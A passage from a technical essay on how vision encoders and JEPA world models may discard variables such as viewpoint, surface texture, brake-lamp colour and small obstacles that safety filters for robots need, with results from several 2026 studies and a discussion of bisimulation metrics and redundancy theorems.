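An encoder that fails the mirror test may still retain the viewpoint. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested this more directly with rendered scenes of a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved around the spheres, the renderer adjusted its aim and zoom to keep both at the same pixels, so only perspective, shading, shadows and the look of the floor revealed the viewing direction. A linear readout recovered the direction from a single picture to within a few degrees, compared with an average error of 90 degrees for guessing. This held for all eight models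 tested, including DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. When the camera moved well outside the range of positions used to fit the readouts, the average error was still only 6 to 8 degrees for seven of the eight models.

The masked autoencoder was among the most accurate, although models of that type had failed the mirror test at every layer. Its latents evidently held the viewing direction of simple scenes, but not in a form that let a classifier compare two views of an unfamiliar shape. Ding chose the best layer of each model, so the results do not guarantee that the last layer holds the direction. When scanned household objects replaced the spheres, the models encoded the direction differently for each pair of objects, so a readout fitted to familiar loads may fail on a new one.

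Matching tests also show that the invariance is partial. In *MV-JEPA*, Zhao, Payani and Ding (2026) used V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta, to find an object among 20 candidates photographed from another angle. The nearest latent belonged to the right object in 51% of cases on one dataset and 53% on another, compared with 5% for guessing. An encoder that ignored only viewpoint would have made almost no mistakes. Zhao and colleagues regard the mistakes as a weakness, and they raised the figures to 66% and 62% with 9,000 further training steps on multiple views of the same object or moment. Such training helps a robot recognise a stack from any side. It could also make the direction of the stack's lean harder to detect, although matching can improve while part of the latent still records the viewing angle.

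A variable in the latent helps only if whatever reads the latent has learned to use it. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, joined a frozen V-JEPA encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. They showed it two copies of a clip and asked which ran faster, or whether both ran at the same speed. A linear probe on the encoder's latents was right 87% of the time. The language model, after training on ordinary captions and questions, was right 34% of the time, about chance for three possible answers. After they added training examples in which only the change between clips determined the answer, it reached 93% with the same frozen encoder.

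A safety filter could fail on the leaning stack in the same way if its training never required it to detect the lean. No fibre is contaminated in that case, so retraining the filter can correct the error without changing the encoder.

In practice, robots' models often have too little invariance. According to *LeanWAM* (2026), several world-action models, which combine a world model with action selection, perform poorly when the camera moves. One of them, Fast-WAM, completed only 16.4% of its tasks under such changes. A model whose latents ignored viewpoint would not have this problem.

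### Ice that looks like wet asphalt

A thin sheet of ice and a film of water can both make a road look dark and shiny. Ice gives tyres much less grip, so a car that brakes in time for a bend on wet asphalt may slide off the road on ice. The road's shape and the objects on it can be identical in both cases, so that only the surface's fine texture and reflections distinguish them.

Cameras record at least some differences between road surfaces. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on weather data and about 22,000 labelled pictures from roadside cameras in New York State. The model classified conditions such as snow, wet and dry with 81.5% accuracy on cameras not used in training. But its categories do not include ice, and it used weather data as well as pictures, so the result does not show whether a picture alone is enough to distinguish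 ice from water.

The alterations used to train DINOv2 and DINOv3 include blurring and colour changes, both of which reward an encoder for ignoring fine surface detail. Many robot engineers welcome this. *Mask World Model* (2026) lists table texture and illumination among "visual nuisance variables", and tests robots by replacing the tablecloth with one in an unseen pattern. A robot arm should work on any tablecloth, but whether texture is a nuisance depends on the task, and a car's encoder may have been trained with similar alterations.

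Encoders nevertheless keep more texture than this training would suggest. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) compared three transformer networks, CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, with VGG-19, an older convolutional network. They took 5,640 photographs of textures and generated simplified versions of each with three algorithms, the simplest of which produces patterns of black and white squares. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbour in one network's latents and checked how near that neighbour was in another's. The three transformers largely placed the same textures close together, even for the simplest patterns. If they had discarded texture, their groupings would have had little in common. VGG-19's groupings matched theirs much less on the simple patterns and more on natural textures.

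The same study asked 51 people to pick the odd one out of three textures after seeing them for a fifth of a second. The transformers' latents predicted people's performance better than VGG-19's. This is only mildly reassuring for the icy road, since drivers often mistake black ice for a wet surface. The comparison also used the layers from each network that best matched people's performance, which may not be the layers a robot builder would choose.

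An encoder that can work without texture has not necessarily discarded it. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to test whether 25 encoders, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, distinguish a figure from its background. Many reached high accuracy on both natural pictures and texturised versions, so they must have used shape, but they could still hold texture information that another task needs.

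World models that train their own encoders may favour texture over everything else. Karmann and colleagues gave the course in a simulated golf game a wood-grain background that did not change during play. LeWorldModel's probe error, which is 0 for perfect recovery and about 1 for guessing, was 0.084 for the wood grain and 0.942 for the player's ball. A road that is icy throughout is as easy to predict as this background, but a single patch of ice is harder to predict. An encoder that the same researchers trained with an inverse-dynamics loss lost the wood grain completely (1.003), because the player's actions did not affect the grain.

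### A glowing hotplate and a lit brake light

A red glow can be the only visible sign of a hazard. A kitchen robot about to put a plastic bowl on a glass hob can see that a plate is hot only if the plate is hot enough to glow. A cooler plate can still melt the bowl without glowing, and then an ordinary camera records no sign of the heat for the encoder to keep. On the road, the glow of the brake lamps on the car in front is, for a moment, the only sign that the car is about to slow down.

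Image encoders learn from copies of images with altered brightness, contrast and colour. They can still register a glowing hotplate or a lit brake lamp, because these alterations usually affect the whole picture, whereas the hotplate or lamp brightens only one region. An encoder can ignore the overall level of light and still record that contrast. Shifts in hue are riskier because they train the encoder to represent red and amber lamps alike, and on a car those lamps mean different things.

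Measurements under poor light fit this picture of partial invariance. *PixIE* (2026), which presents a method for brightening dark photographs, compares the features that several encoders produce for a clean image and for a degraded low-light version of it. At the deepest layer examined, DINOv3's features changed least, but they still changed. The comparison covers darkness across the whole image, so it does not directly measure the effect of turning on a single lamp.

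World models built on frozen encoders provide another test, since a colour change that left every latent the same could not affect their plans. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) ran DINO-WM on PushT, a standard task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Success fell from 94% to 18% when they changed the colour of the block, and to 10% when they changed the background. Colour may not account for the whole fall, because success was only 12% with the usual colours when the goals came from random movements instead of expert demonstrations.

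Other papers report milder effects on the same model, DINO-WM. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) found that DINO-WM did only moderately worse on PushT when objects changed in appearance, whereas LeWorldModel's success collapsed. In tests reported in *JEPA-Bisim*, DINO-WM lost 10% of its success rate under a slight change of colour, 30% under a large one and 40% under a strong colour gradient. The three papers differ on the size of the effect, but all of them rule out complete invariance to colour.

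This still leaves the hotplate unsafe. The colour changes in these experiments disrupted the planners but carried no useful information. A filter trained without examples of a glowing plate may receive a different latent when the plate glows, but it has not learned to treat that difference as a warning.

For a JEPA that trains its own encoder, how the light changes over time matters most. In a running game by Karmann and colleagues, sky colour was among the features LeWorldModel kept best, with an error of 0.005. A brake lamp comes on without much warning, so an encoder may drop it, like Pendharkar's random corner patch, unless the lamp helps predict how the car ahead will move. The lamp can help only if the frames are far enough apart for the car to slow noticeably between them.

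### A thin chain and a dropped screw

An object that takes up only a few pixels in a camera image can determine whether an action does harm. If a thin chain hangs across the entrance to a loading bay, it catches a delivery robot that drives in and pulls it over, but the same path is safe when the chain is unhooked. In a factory, a screw that drops onto the rail of a sliding carriage jams the carriage the next time it moves.

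Some of this information is lost before the encoder receives the image. World models such as LeWorldModel use images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the image spans 5 metres, each pixel covers about 2.2 centimetres, so a chain 1 centimetre thick is less than half a pixel wide. A higher-resolution image would fix that, but it would not help with objects that are plainly visible, which world models can also lose.

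*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a benchmark for studying scenes with several small objects. A disc, seen from above, has to push one of the objects into a coloured zone. Each object is about 13 pixels wide in the encoder's input image. On the easiest of the four difficulty levels, the disc only has to reach a zone itself. A hand-written controller that reads all positions from the simulator solves the three easier levels in every trial. On the hardest level, it succeeds in 28% of trials within the time limit, and in every trial when allowed three times as many steps.

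LeWorldModel succeeds in 98% of trials on PushT but succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM across three training runs. It failed almost every time even on the easiest level, where there is nothing to push.

Strohm and colleagues traced the failure to the encoder. They trained small neural networks to read positions from the latent and measured the error in the simulator's 512-pixel-wide frame. The error was 168 pixels for the obstacles and 163 for the disc, which represents the agent. Always guessing the average position gives an error of about 165, so the latent contained no usable information about either position.

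A second test checked whether the model's predictions depended on the action. The researchers gave the predictor 32 random actions from the same starting latent and compared the spread of the predicted latents with their distance from the starting latent. The ratio was 0.67 on PushT and 0.00038 on SLIM. On SLIM, the predicted cost varied by only about 0.1% of its average across 1,000 random plans, so the planner could hardly distinguish between them. A safety filter on these latents would likewise be unable to distinguish a path that hits an object from one that misses it.

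### Why larger objects did not help

The obvious explanation is that the objects were too small to matter to the training loss. Strohm and colleagues tested this by doubling the objects' radius, which increased each one's area from about 0.3% to 1.1% of the frame. They also made two versions in which the scene responds more to the robot, with lighter objects that slide further and a larger, faster disc. For each version, they measured how much of the frame changes per step under random actions. The last column gives the results with the inverse-dynamics loss, which they added to fix the problem.

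| Version of SLIM | Share of frame that changes | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35% | 0.005 | 0.323 |
| Objects with doubled radius | 0.36% | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| More responsive scene | 1.10% | 0.100 | 0.558 |
| Most responsive scene | 1.65% | 0.530 | 0.595 |

Larger objects made no difference to LeWorldModel, which failed in all 400 trials. A more responsive scene raised its success rate from 0.005 to 0.530. Some of the gain may come from easier tasks, since the hand-written controller also did better in these versions, solving every level within the time limit. But the encoder also became more sensitive to actions. The ratio that measures this sensitivity rose from about 0.0003 with the large objects to 0.88 in both responsive versions.

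The researchers attribute this to the prediction loss. If actions change little of the picture, an encoder that ignores the disc and the objects makes predictions that are only slightly worse, or no worse. SIGReg does not prevent this, because it does not determine which variables the latents encode. In the standard version, random actions moved an object by about 1 pixel in 25 steps, because the disc rarely hit anything. On PushT, random actions moved the large block by 27 pixels.

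The experiment is stronger evidence against size alone as the cause than for this explanation. The measure uses random actions, but the models learned from recordings in which a scripted policy often pushed objects by design. At least one object moved in 67% of steps in a sample of those recordings, compared with 46% for the block in PushT's recordings. Also, no single threshold fits both tasks. LeWorldModel plans well on PushT, where about 0.6% of the frame changes, but succeeds in only a tenth of trials on SLIM when 1.10% changes.

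If the explanation is broadly right, a model can lose a large pallet that stands still and never responds to the robot as easily as it loses a screw. This would be a safety problem, because a robot that has learned from careful driving has seldom touched the things it must avoid. The risk may be smaller for a robot that carries its own camera, since almost the whole image changes whenever the robot moves. SLIM, however, uses a fixed camera above the scene, as many factory cells do.

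### Requiring the latent to record the action

In the repaired model, a small extra network is trained to recover the action both from two consecutive latents and from the first latent paired with a prediction of the second. The researchers remove this network after training, so planning uses the same components as in the original model.

Average success on SLIM rose from 0.003 to 0.348, and the error in reading positions fell from 163 to 8.5 pixels for the disc and from 168 to 15 for the objects. Most of the gain came from the easiest level, where success reached 99%. On the level that requires the disc to steer a push, success rose from almost zero to 16%, and a policy that ignores the goal never succeeds there. The 24% success rate on the simpler pushing level means less, because moving in one well-chosen direction already succeeds 20% of the time. Success on the hardest level stayed at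 zero.

Control experiments suggest that the change in the encoder matters. When the requirement to encode the action applied only to the predicted latents, 4 of 400 trials succeeded (1%). When it applied only to the encoder's own latents, success averaged 29.8%. Training the extra network on shuffled, and therefore incorrect, actions left success at 0.2%. Frozen features from DINOv2, a stronger encoder trained on other images, did not solve the problem either. Success was 4.8% without the extra loss and 16.3% with it.

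The repair is not fully reliable. In scenes with walls, four of five repaired models reached about 0.30, but the fifth reached 0.010. A larger encoder with the same number of training passes succeeded in 3% of trials, and the error in reading object positions rose from 15 to 72 pixels.

It is also surprising that the repair recovers the objects, because the action determines how the disc moves but not where the objects are. Strohm and colleagues present this recovery as an observation that does not follow from the loss. An inverse-dynamics loss might therefore help less with an obstacle that the robot can never influence.

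### Obstacles that no action moves

Karmann and colleagues tested such obstacles in two simple games. In one, a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus as the scene scrolls past. In the other, the player steers a golf ball past moving bars and crosses. The table gives the probe errors for three ways of preventing collapse. The researchers count a feature as kept if its error is at most 0.1.

| What the probe had to recover | SIGReg (LeWorldModel) | Inverse-dynamics loss | MotionJEPA |
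|---|---|---|---|
| Player's dinosaur | 0.983 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| Cactus | 0.769 | 0.434 | 0.011 |
| Player's golf ball | 0.942 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Moving bars | 1.002 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| Moving crosses | 1.001 | 0.986 | 0.083 |

The models trained with an inverse-dynamics loss kept information about what the player controls, but they lost the golf obstacles completely and kept only part of the information about the cactus. Only MotionJEPA, the researchers' own model, kept all five features. The inverse-dynamics models used that loss instead of SIGReg, whereas the repaired model on SLIM used both, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Both results are still consistent with the idea that an inverse-dynamics loss preserves information about the robot and the things it pushes better than information about the things it only has to avoid.

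The training loss did not show these failures. While LeWorldModel trained on the running game, the probe error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps and then climbed back to 1.0 by 20,000. Tuning the training settings didn't reliably help. A search over settings lowered the average error across all features of that game from 0.394 to 0.282, but the error for the cactus, the one feature that can end the game, rose from 0.769 to 0.990. The average gives the cactus no extra weight, so it can improve even when the cactus error gets worse.

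A planner evaluates actions using predicted latents, so an obstacle must be kept in those as well as in the latent of the current image. After five predicted steps, MotionJEPA's error grew from 0.011 to 0.243 for the cactus and from 0.083 to 0.348 for the crosses.

### Keeping only one of two balls

An encoder can also retain information about an obstacle but lose information about the object being controlled. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while a red ball moves only in response to actions. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one, so a planner needs both positions.

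To find out what the encoder had kept, the researchers compared the distance between the latents of many image pairs with the distance each ball had moved between the two images. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball. The latents varied widely from image to image, so the encoder had not collapsed. Zhu and colleagues call such an encoder "lazy". An encoder trained with a newer regulariser, VISReg, failed in the same way.

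For a safety filter, a latent that omits the red ball is hardly better than one that omits the white ball. A collision depends on the balls' relative positions, which one known position does not determine. If the latent really omits the red ball, almost every fibre is contaminated for some push.

This measurement is weaker than the one on SLIM because it compares distances and could miss a position that a capable probe might recover. However, planning did fail in this scene.

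Zhu and colleagues fixed the encoder by adding a small network that has to recover the positions and sizes of the important objects from the latent during training. The latent then tracked both balls, and planning succeeded. However, someone has to choose those objects before training. An engineer might think to include the chain, but probably not a screw that falls onto the rail a month later.

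## The case for discarding variation

Defenders of learned invariance argue that an encoder that keeps everything has dangers of its own, though it may look safer because no one can list in advance every object that a robot might need to notice. Such a model uses capacity on noise, needs more data and can fail when something irrelevant changes. A robot that misjudges its surroundings because someone repainted a wall, for example, can hurt people.

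### Leaves, ripples and a fork in the road

The JEPA design grew out of this argument. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argues that no model can predict every pixel of a future video frame. The texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind and ripples on a pond cannot be predicted accurately over long periods, at least without enormous resources. A model that has to output pixels must still guess these details. Foliage also tends to fill more of a picture than any hazard does, so a loss that sums errors over pixels gives foliage more weight.

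Suppose a car approaches a fork, and in the recordings half the cars turn left and half turn right. The pixel prediction with the smallest average squared error blends the two outcomes into a faint car on each branch, an image that matches neither. A JEPA predicts a latent instead of pixels. In LeCun's account of this example, the latent holds the car's position, orientation and velocity and omits the roadside trees and the texture of the sidewalk. The predictor can take an extra input for the choice of branch. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models (2023)* describes this input as a place for relevant information about the future that the present doesn't contain. The model can then represent two distinct futures, and it needs only one prediction for all the images in which the car is in the same place but the leaves differ.

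LeCun considers this kind of abstraction essential to science as well. *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), uses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, as an example. The law relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and amount, and leaves out the position and velocity of every molecule. Nobody could measure those, and the prediction works without them.

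The gas law also has no term for the type of gas. A tank of nitrogen and a tank of mixed hydrogen and oxygen with the same volume, temperature and number of molecules have practically the same pressure, but a spark would make only the second explode. If the latent consists of the law's variables, both tanks lie on the same fibre, which is contaminated for the action of making a spark.

An engineer avoids this mistake by using chemistry to answer questions about sparks. LeCun proposes a similar approach for machines, with a hierarchy whose lower levels keep detail and predict the near future, while higher levels drop detail and predict further ahead. A driver can estimate an arrival time without knowing the state of each traffic light on the way, but needs to know the state of the next one. LeCun treats deciding which level suits a given problem as a separate question.

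The 2022 proposal also includes ways to limit what the encoder drops. Training should make the latent as informative about the input as possible while keeping it predictable, which keeps fibres small, though a small fibre can still be contaminated. Designers can also add small networks trained to predict variables they know to be relevant. LeCun acknowledges that without such additions, the architectures of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what the latent leaves out.

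The safety checks in this design depend on the same latents, since the guardrail costs meant to rule out dangerous plans take predicted latents as input (LeCun, *World Models*, 2026 lecture slides). The hierarchy helps only if the lowest encoder keeps the relevant detail, because in the 2022 design each higher encoder works from the output of the one below. *Real World. Real Intelligence*, from AMI Labs, the company LeCun now chairs, describes world models that ignore unpredictable details and lists applications where mistakes are dangerous, including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. The argument is sound for details that are both unpredictable and irrelevant, such as leaves, but the JEPA also dropped Pendharkar's random bit, which was relevant.

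### The price of keeping more

DINO-WM discards some variation, but it keeps much more than LeWorldModel. It represents an image with 196 patches of 384 numbers each, or 75,264 numbers, compared with 192 for LeWorldModel. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster and finishes a full plan in under a second. Speed matters for safety because a robot that needs most of a minute to plan acts on an outdated image of its surroundings.

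The smaller latent did not always reduce performance. On PushT, LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM even when DINO-WM also received readings of the agent's position and movement. It did slightly worse at moving a cube with a robot arm, and worse in a simple navigation task with two rooms. A decoder trained to turn LeWorldModel's predicted latents back into pictures of the arm and cube reproduced the overall scene but did not fully preserve the angle of the gripper.

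One test of LeWorldModel used its prediction error to measure whether it registers surprising events. In three environments, an object either changed colour suddenly or jumped to a random place. The jumps raised the error significantly in all three, while the colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A defender of invariance would want an alarm to respond this way if colour never signalled danger, but a sudden change of colour can signal danger, as when a brake lamp comes on.

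Blur is a clearer case of harmful sensitivity because it changes the image but not the world. In *PhiJEPA*, Yamada and Tsai (2026) trained versions of DINO-WM on several frozen encoders and tested them on PushT. They blurred or partly covered the starting image, left the goal image clean, and had the agent carry out one plan without observing the scene again. A distorted latent can lead to a bad plan even though the block has not moved. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the plan succeeded.

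| Encoder | Clean | Moderate blur | Strong blur | Block covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 67 | 70 | 53 | 28 |
| iBOT | 88 | 75 | 54 | 18 |
| LeJEPA | 86 | 57 | 3 | 29 |
| Simple I-JEPA | 77 | 49 | 6 | 33 |
| PhiJEPA | 80 | 81 | 40 | 33 |

PhiJEPA, the researchers' own encoder, learns from images with random changes to colour, sharpness and noise, and is also trained to predict the latents of the clean originals. Simple I-JEPA has neither the altered images nor this extra prediction step. Under moderate blur, which was part of its training, PhiJEPA succeeded at a simulated pushing task 81% of the time, compared with 49% for I-JEPA. PhiJEPA's success rate halved under strong blur, which was outside the training range. A real arm that misjudges a block's position because of a smeared lens could hit something else.

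Covering the block hurt every encoder's performance. PhiJEPA's training also produces a predictor that fills in hidden patches from visible ones, and using it raised success from 33% to 59%. When moderate blur was added, it raised success from 33% to 65%, while Simple I-JEPA's predictor reached only 25%. In the test, the predictor was given the locations of the covered patches, and the hidden object was always the block. Yamada and Tsai warn that when the visible part does not determine what is hidden, the predictor may fill in plausible but wrong content. In a warehouse, it might fill in empty floor where a person is standing.

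Yamada and Tsai state that their method treats changes in colour and sharpness as nuisances, and they expect it to help less where fine colour or texture matters. Their results suggest that the training preserves at least some of this information. A linear classifier identified textures with 71.3% accuracy using PhiJEPA's features and 66.8% using Simple I-JEPA's. For flowers, the figures were 91.6% and 86.7%. Several encoders trained to match altered views scored higher than PhiJEPA on both tasks.

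### When two states may count as one

A more principled way to discard variation is to merge two states only if nothing that matters could ever turn out differently between them. This is the idea of bisimulation. It applies to states with the same rewards and the same future under the same actions, where a reward is a number that scores each step and can count harm as a large loss. *JEPA-Bisim* starts from a graded version that Castro published in 2020. For two states z and z′ and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, the distance is

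d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ W₁(P(z), P(z′)).

Here r(z) is the average reward that the policy earns in its next step from z, so the first term compares immediate rewards. P(z) is the probability distribution of the next state. W₁, the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The second term therefore compares the next states by their own rewards and the states that follow them, and so on indefinitely. The discount γ, which is between 0 and 1, multiplies a difference k steps ahead by γᵏ, so later differences have less weight.

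An ideal version of this would answer the five-step argument. If the reward counted every harm and the comparison covered each available action separately, two states at distance zero would be equally safe under every action, so merging them could not contaminate a fibre. Red and blue cubes would share a latent until somebody installed the trapdoor. But nobody could compute such a distance without already knowing every hazard, and Tramèr and colleagues' perfect distance has the same problem.

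Castro's version is less strict, because it averages over the actions that the policy takes. Suppose a robot in the hall with the wet floor drives straight in a share s of crossings, whether the floor is wet or dry, and takes the detour otherwise. Its average reward is 200s lower on a wet floor than on a dry one, which is a difference of 100 for s = 0.5 and 2 for s = 0.01. A more careful policy therefore weakens the training signal for the encoder to keep gloss. If the robot always takes the detour, the difference is zero and the metric merges wet and dry floors, although driving straight across a wet floor is as dangerous as before.

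### New backgrounds for a maze

To make DINO-WM less sensitive to the background, JEPA-Bisim adds a small network that reduces each DINOv2 patch from 384 numbers to 32, and trains it together with a predictor. One part of the loss penalises errors in predicting the next latent. Another pushes the distance between the latents of two recorded states towards γ times the distance between their predicted next latents. The recorded actions in the two states may differ, so the comparison mixes the effect of the state with the effect of the action.

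In the maze pictures, the direction in which DINOv2's features vary most mainly reflected background and layout. An ordinary regulariser would reward the model for keeping variation in every direction, including this one, so after a warm-up period the researchers used a regulariser that exempts it. The invariance therefore came partly from their own judgement about the background, not only from the bisimulation loss.

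In the main test, a ball has to reach a target in a maze. The models learned from 2,000 random trajectories, and the researchers ran 50 trials under each condition. A second version of DINO-WM had altered backgrounds in 40% of its training data. The other two models had no such changes in theirs. The table gives each model's success rate with the usual background, then the percentage of that rate lost under each change. A minus sign marks a gain.

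| Condition | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, varied backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background (success rate) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Slight colour change | 10.0 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| Colour gradient | 25.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Large colour change | 30.0 | 17.1 | −10.3 |
| Large colour gradient | 40.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Moving dots | 2.5 | 0.0 | −5.1 |
| Mean of the five changes | 21.5 | 7.8 | −3.1 |

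The gains are probably due to chance, because the 10.3% gain is 43 successes in 50 trials instead of 39. DINO-WM's 40% loss, from 40 successes to 24, is too large to dismiss as chance. Training on varied backgrounds is a much simpler remedy. It removed most of the average loss but did not protect against the strongest gradient, which the training images did not cover.

The bisimulation loss alone did not produce this robustness. When the researchers trained the visual encoder from scratch instead of starting from DINOv2, the model succeeded in 68% of trials with the usual background. Under the changes, its success rate fell by an average of 29.4% relative to that rate, a larger drop than plain DINO-WM's.

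On PushT, with only 1,000 training samples, changes to the scene reduced DINO-WM's success rate by an average of 47.6% and the invariant model's by 7.8%. In the usual scene, however, the invariant model had a lower success rate, 0.36 against 0.48. Average success rates under the changes were therefore about 0.33 for the invariant model and 0.25 for DINO-WM. If the five changes were equally common, the invariant model would do better overall only when changed scenes made up more than about 60% of trials. DINO-WM would be the better choice for a factory cell with fixed lighting, while the invariant model might be better for a robot that works in a different house every day.

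### If a dot could collide

The ball passes through the moving dots in the maze because the researchers built the simulation that way, so ignoring the dots is correct. If a dot could stop or damage the ball, ignoring it would be a fault. The dots do not occur in the training data, so the model has no way to learn what a collision does. To the extent that its latent omits the dots, a corridor with a dot in the ball's path and an empty corridor map to the same latent state, although moving forward would be safe only in the empty one. The steady success rate under moving dots would then be evidence that the planner does not avoid obstacles.

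DINO-WM would not steer around the dots either, since its planner only minimizes the distance between the predicted latent and the goal's. But moving dots reduced its success on PushT by 75%, compared with 17% for the invariant model, so its latents or predictions evidently respond to them in that task. This sensitivity is a nuisance while the dots are harmless, but if the dots became dangerous, engineers could train a filter to use it.

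Colliding dots in the training data would also change the outcome for the invariant model. A dot that blocks the ball changes where the ball goes next, so the bisimulation loss would push blocked and free states apart. How strongly it did so would depend on how often collisions occurred. The training compares states with 200 others from a store of up to 1,000. If one state in 1,000 comes just before a collision and the 200 are drawn at random, they include such a state only about 18% of the time.

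Some harm leaves the motion unchanged. If a dot scratched or burned the ball without slowing it down, the damaged and undamaged states would lead to the same next position, and only the reward term could separate them. JEPA-Bisim drops that term. Its researchers argue that similar transitions are enough to define equivalence, and that rewards would tie the encoder to one task when the aim is a model that can plan for many. When they added a network to predict the reward, its error fell to almost zero early in training, so they concluded that rewards had little to add. That test used the maze task, where the aim is to reach a target, so it provides little evidence about a reward that records damage.

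Dropping the reward term also makes the formula treat all states as the same. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. Without rewards, each distance equals γ times an average of other distances, so none can exceed γD. Therefore D ≤ γD, and because γ is less than 1, D must be zero. In the full metric, every difference between states ultimately comes from a difference in reward. The trained model has to rely on its regulariser to keep the latents apart, and the regulariser is not defined in terms of harm.

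The paper proves that if two states are close in the metric and the encoder preserves the metric well, their expected planning costs over T steps differ by at most a multiple of T times the states' distance in the metric. But the theorem defines cost as the distance between the current latent and the goal's latent, so a collision that doesn't affect the latent adds nothing to the cost.

### Errors of sensitivity

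If an encoder kept every difference the camera records, the five-step argument would apply only to differences the camera misses. The safety filter would still have to learn which differences to ignore. If ten irrelevant features can each take two values, every situation has 1,024 versions. A good filter does not need training on all of them, but it has to learn from limited examples that none of the ten features matters. The assumption that some variation is irrelevant has moved from the encoder to the filter, where it can also be wrong.

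Retaining information can even make a robot perform worse if its filter is inaccurate. Suppose the delivery robot's latent includes gloss, and its filter misclassifies wet floors and dry floors equally often. The robot takes the detour whenever the filter classifies the floor as wet. The table compares the robot's expected loss per crossing with the expected loss under the best policy that doesn't use gloss.

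| Chance that the floor is wet | Without gloss | With gloss, 10% errors | With gloss, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

In the last case, the robot would do better to ignore gloss and always drive straight, because needless detours outweigh the filter's benefit. An engineer who knew the filter's error rates could program the robot to do this, but trusting the filter without measuring its errors is dangerous.

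Errors of sensitivity are easier to find and repair than errors of invariance. Engineers can repaint the wall, watch the success rate fall and train on more colours without changing the encoder. They discover an error of invariance only if a test includes the hazard, and retraining the filter cannot restore the missing variable. But nearly every robot meets changes in light and background, while few may ever meet a hazard that depends on a discarded variable. LeCun credits automatic emergency braking, which relies on convolutional networks, with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions in Europe. These systems must recognise cars of any colour in many kinds of light. The figure covers the whole system and does not isolate the benefit of invariance, but a braking system that failed on unfamiliar paint would prevent fewer collisions.

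A robot can use different representations for planning and safety. JEPA-Bisim computes the full DINOv2 features before compressing them, so a safety filter could use the full features while the planner uses the smaller latent. This would protect the first step of a plan. Checking later steps the same way would require a second predictor for the full features, which would sacrifice some of the efficiency that made the smaller latent attractive.

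## The reply that real hazards show in several features

A robot needs the fuller DINOv2 features for safety only if the smaller latent can leave out a danger, and a defender of invariance may doubt that this happens often. A warehouse fire gives off light, smoke, heat and sound, so an encoder has to lose all four signs to miss it. Most things that can injure someone involve a lot of mass, energy or movement, and these tend to affect their surroundings in several ways. People also add signs on purpose, as when gas suppliers give natural gas a smell or road crews put out warning boards, cones and flashing lights together.

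In the five-step argument, a safe state x and a dangerous state x′ differ only in an ignored variable v. If the dangerous value of v always changes another variable w that the encoder keeps, no such pair occurs. For example, a real pallet cannot burn without producing light, smoke, heat or sound.

This version of the reply is a reconstruction. Its main premise, that important facts about a scene show up in many parts of it, comes from research on other questions.

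### Two theories of redundant information

Much of the theory of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, relies on a premise of this kind. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, treat the training data as pairs of views, X and S. These can be two altered copies of a photograph, or the images and the sound of one video. T stands for whatever a later task needs to know. They assume that

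I(X; T | S) ≤ ε,

where the left side is the information, in bits, that X adds about T for someone who already has S. From this they prove that if an encoder's latent carries as much information about S as possible, it keeps all of X's information about T except at most ε. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, reach a similar result for linear predictions from the latent, and *Information Theory-Guided Heuristic Progressive Multi-View Coding* (2023) extends the assumption to more than two views. If a fire is both visible and audible, an encoder that learns to predict the sound from the picture should therefore keep the fire.

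The theorem applies only to facts that both views contain. Every patch in a picture of a red lamp is red, but if training shifts the hue of one copy at random, that copy no longer shows the original colour, and training gives the encoder little reason to keep it. Tsai and colleagues call the assumption mild for altered photographs, because the alterations change an image's style while later tasks depend on its content. That is doubtful for ice on asphalt, where the texture and reflections that show the hazard would probably count as style.

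A small ε can also let the encoder discard information about a rare hazard. If the hall floor is wet 1% of the time, learning whether it is wet provides 0.081 bits of information on average. If it is wet 0.1% of the time, the figure is 0.011 bits. An ε of 0.1 bits would therefore let the encoder discard all information about the water.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a stronger result in *Natural Latents*, where they ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. They call a variable redundant over several parts of the world if each part alone determines it. One of their examples is the colour of a bicycle, which any small patch of its picture reveals. A latent variable mediates between the parts if the parts are statistically independent given that variable. Their first theorem states that such a latent determines every variable that is redundant over the parts.

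The proof is short for two parts, X₁ and X₂. If the variable is redundant, one can calculate it from either part, as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂), and the two results always agree. The results are also independent given the mediating latent. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so the latent determines the variable's value.

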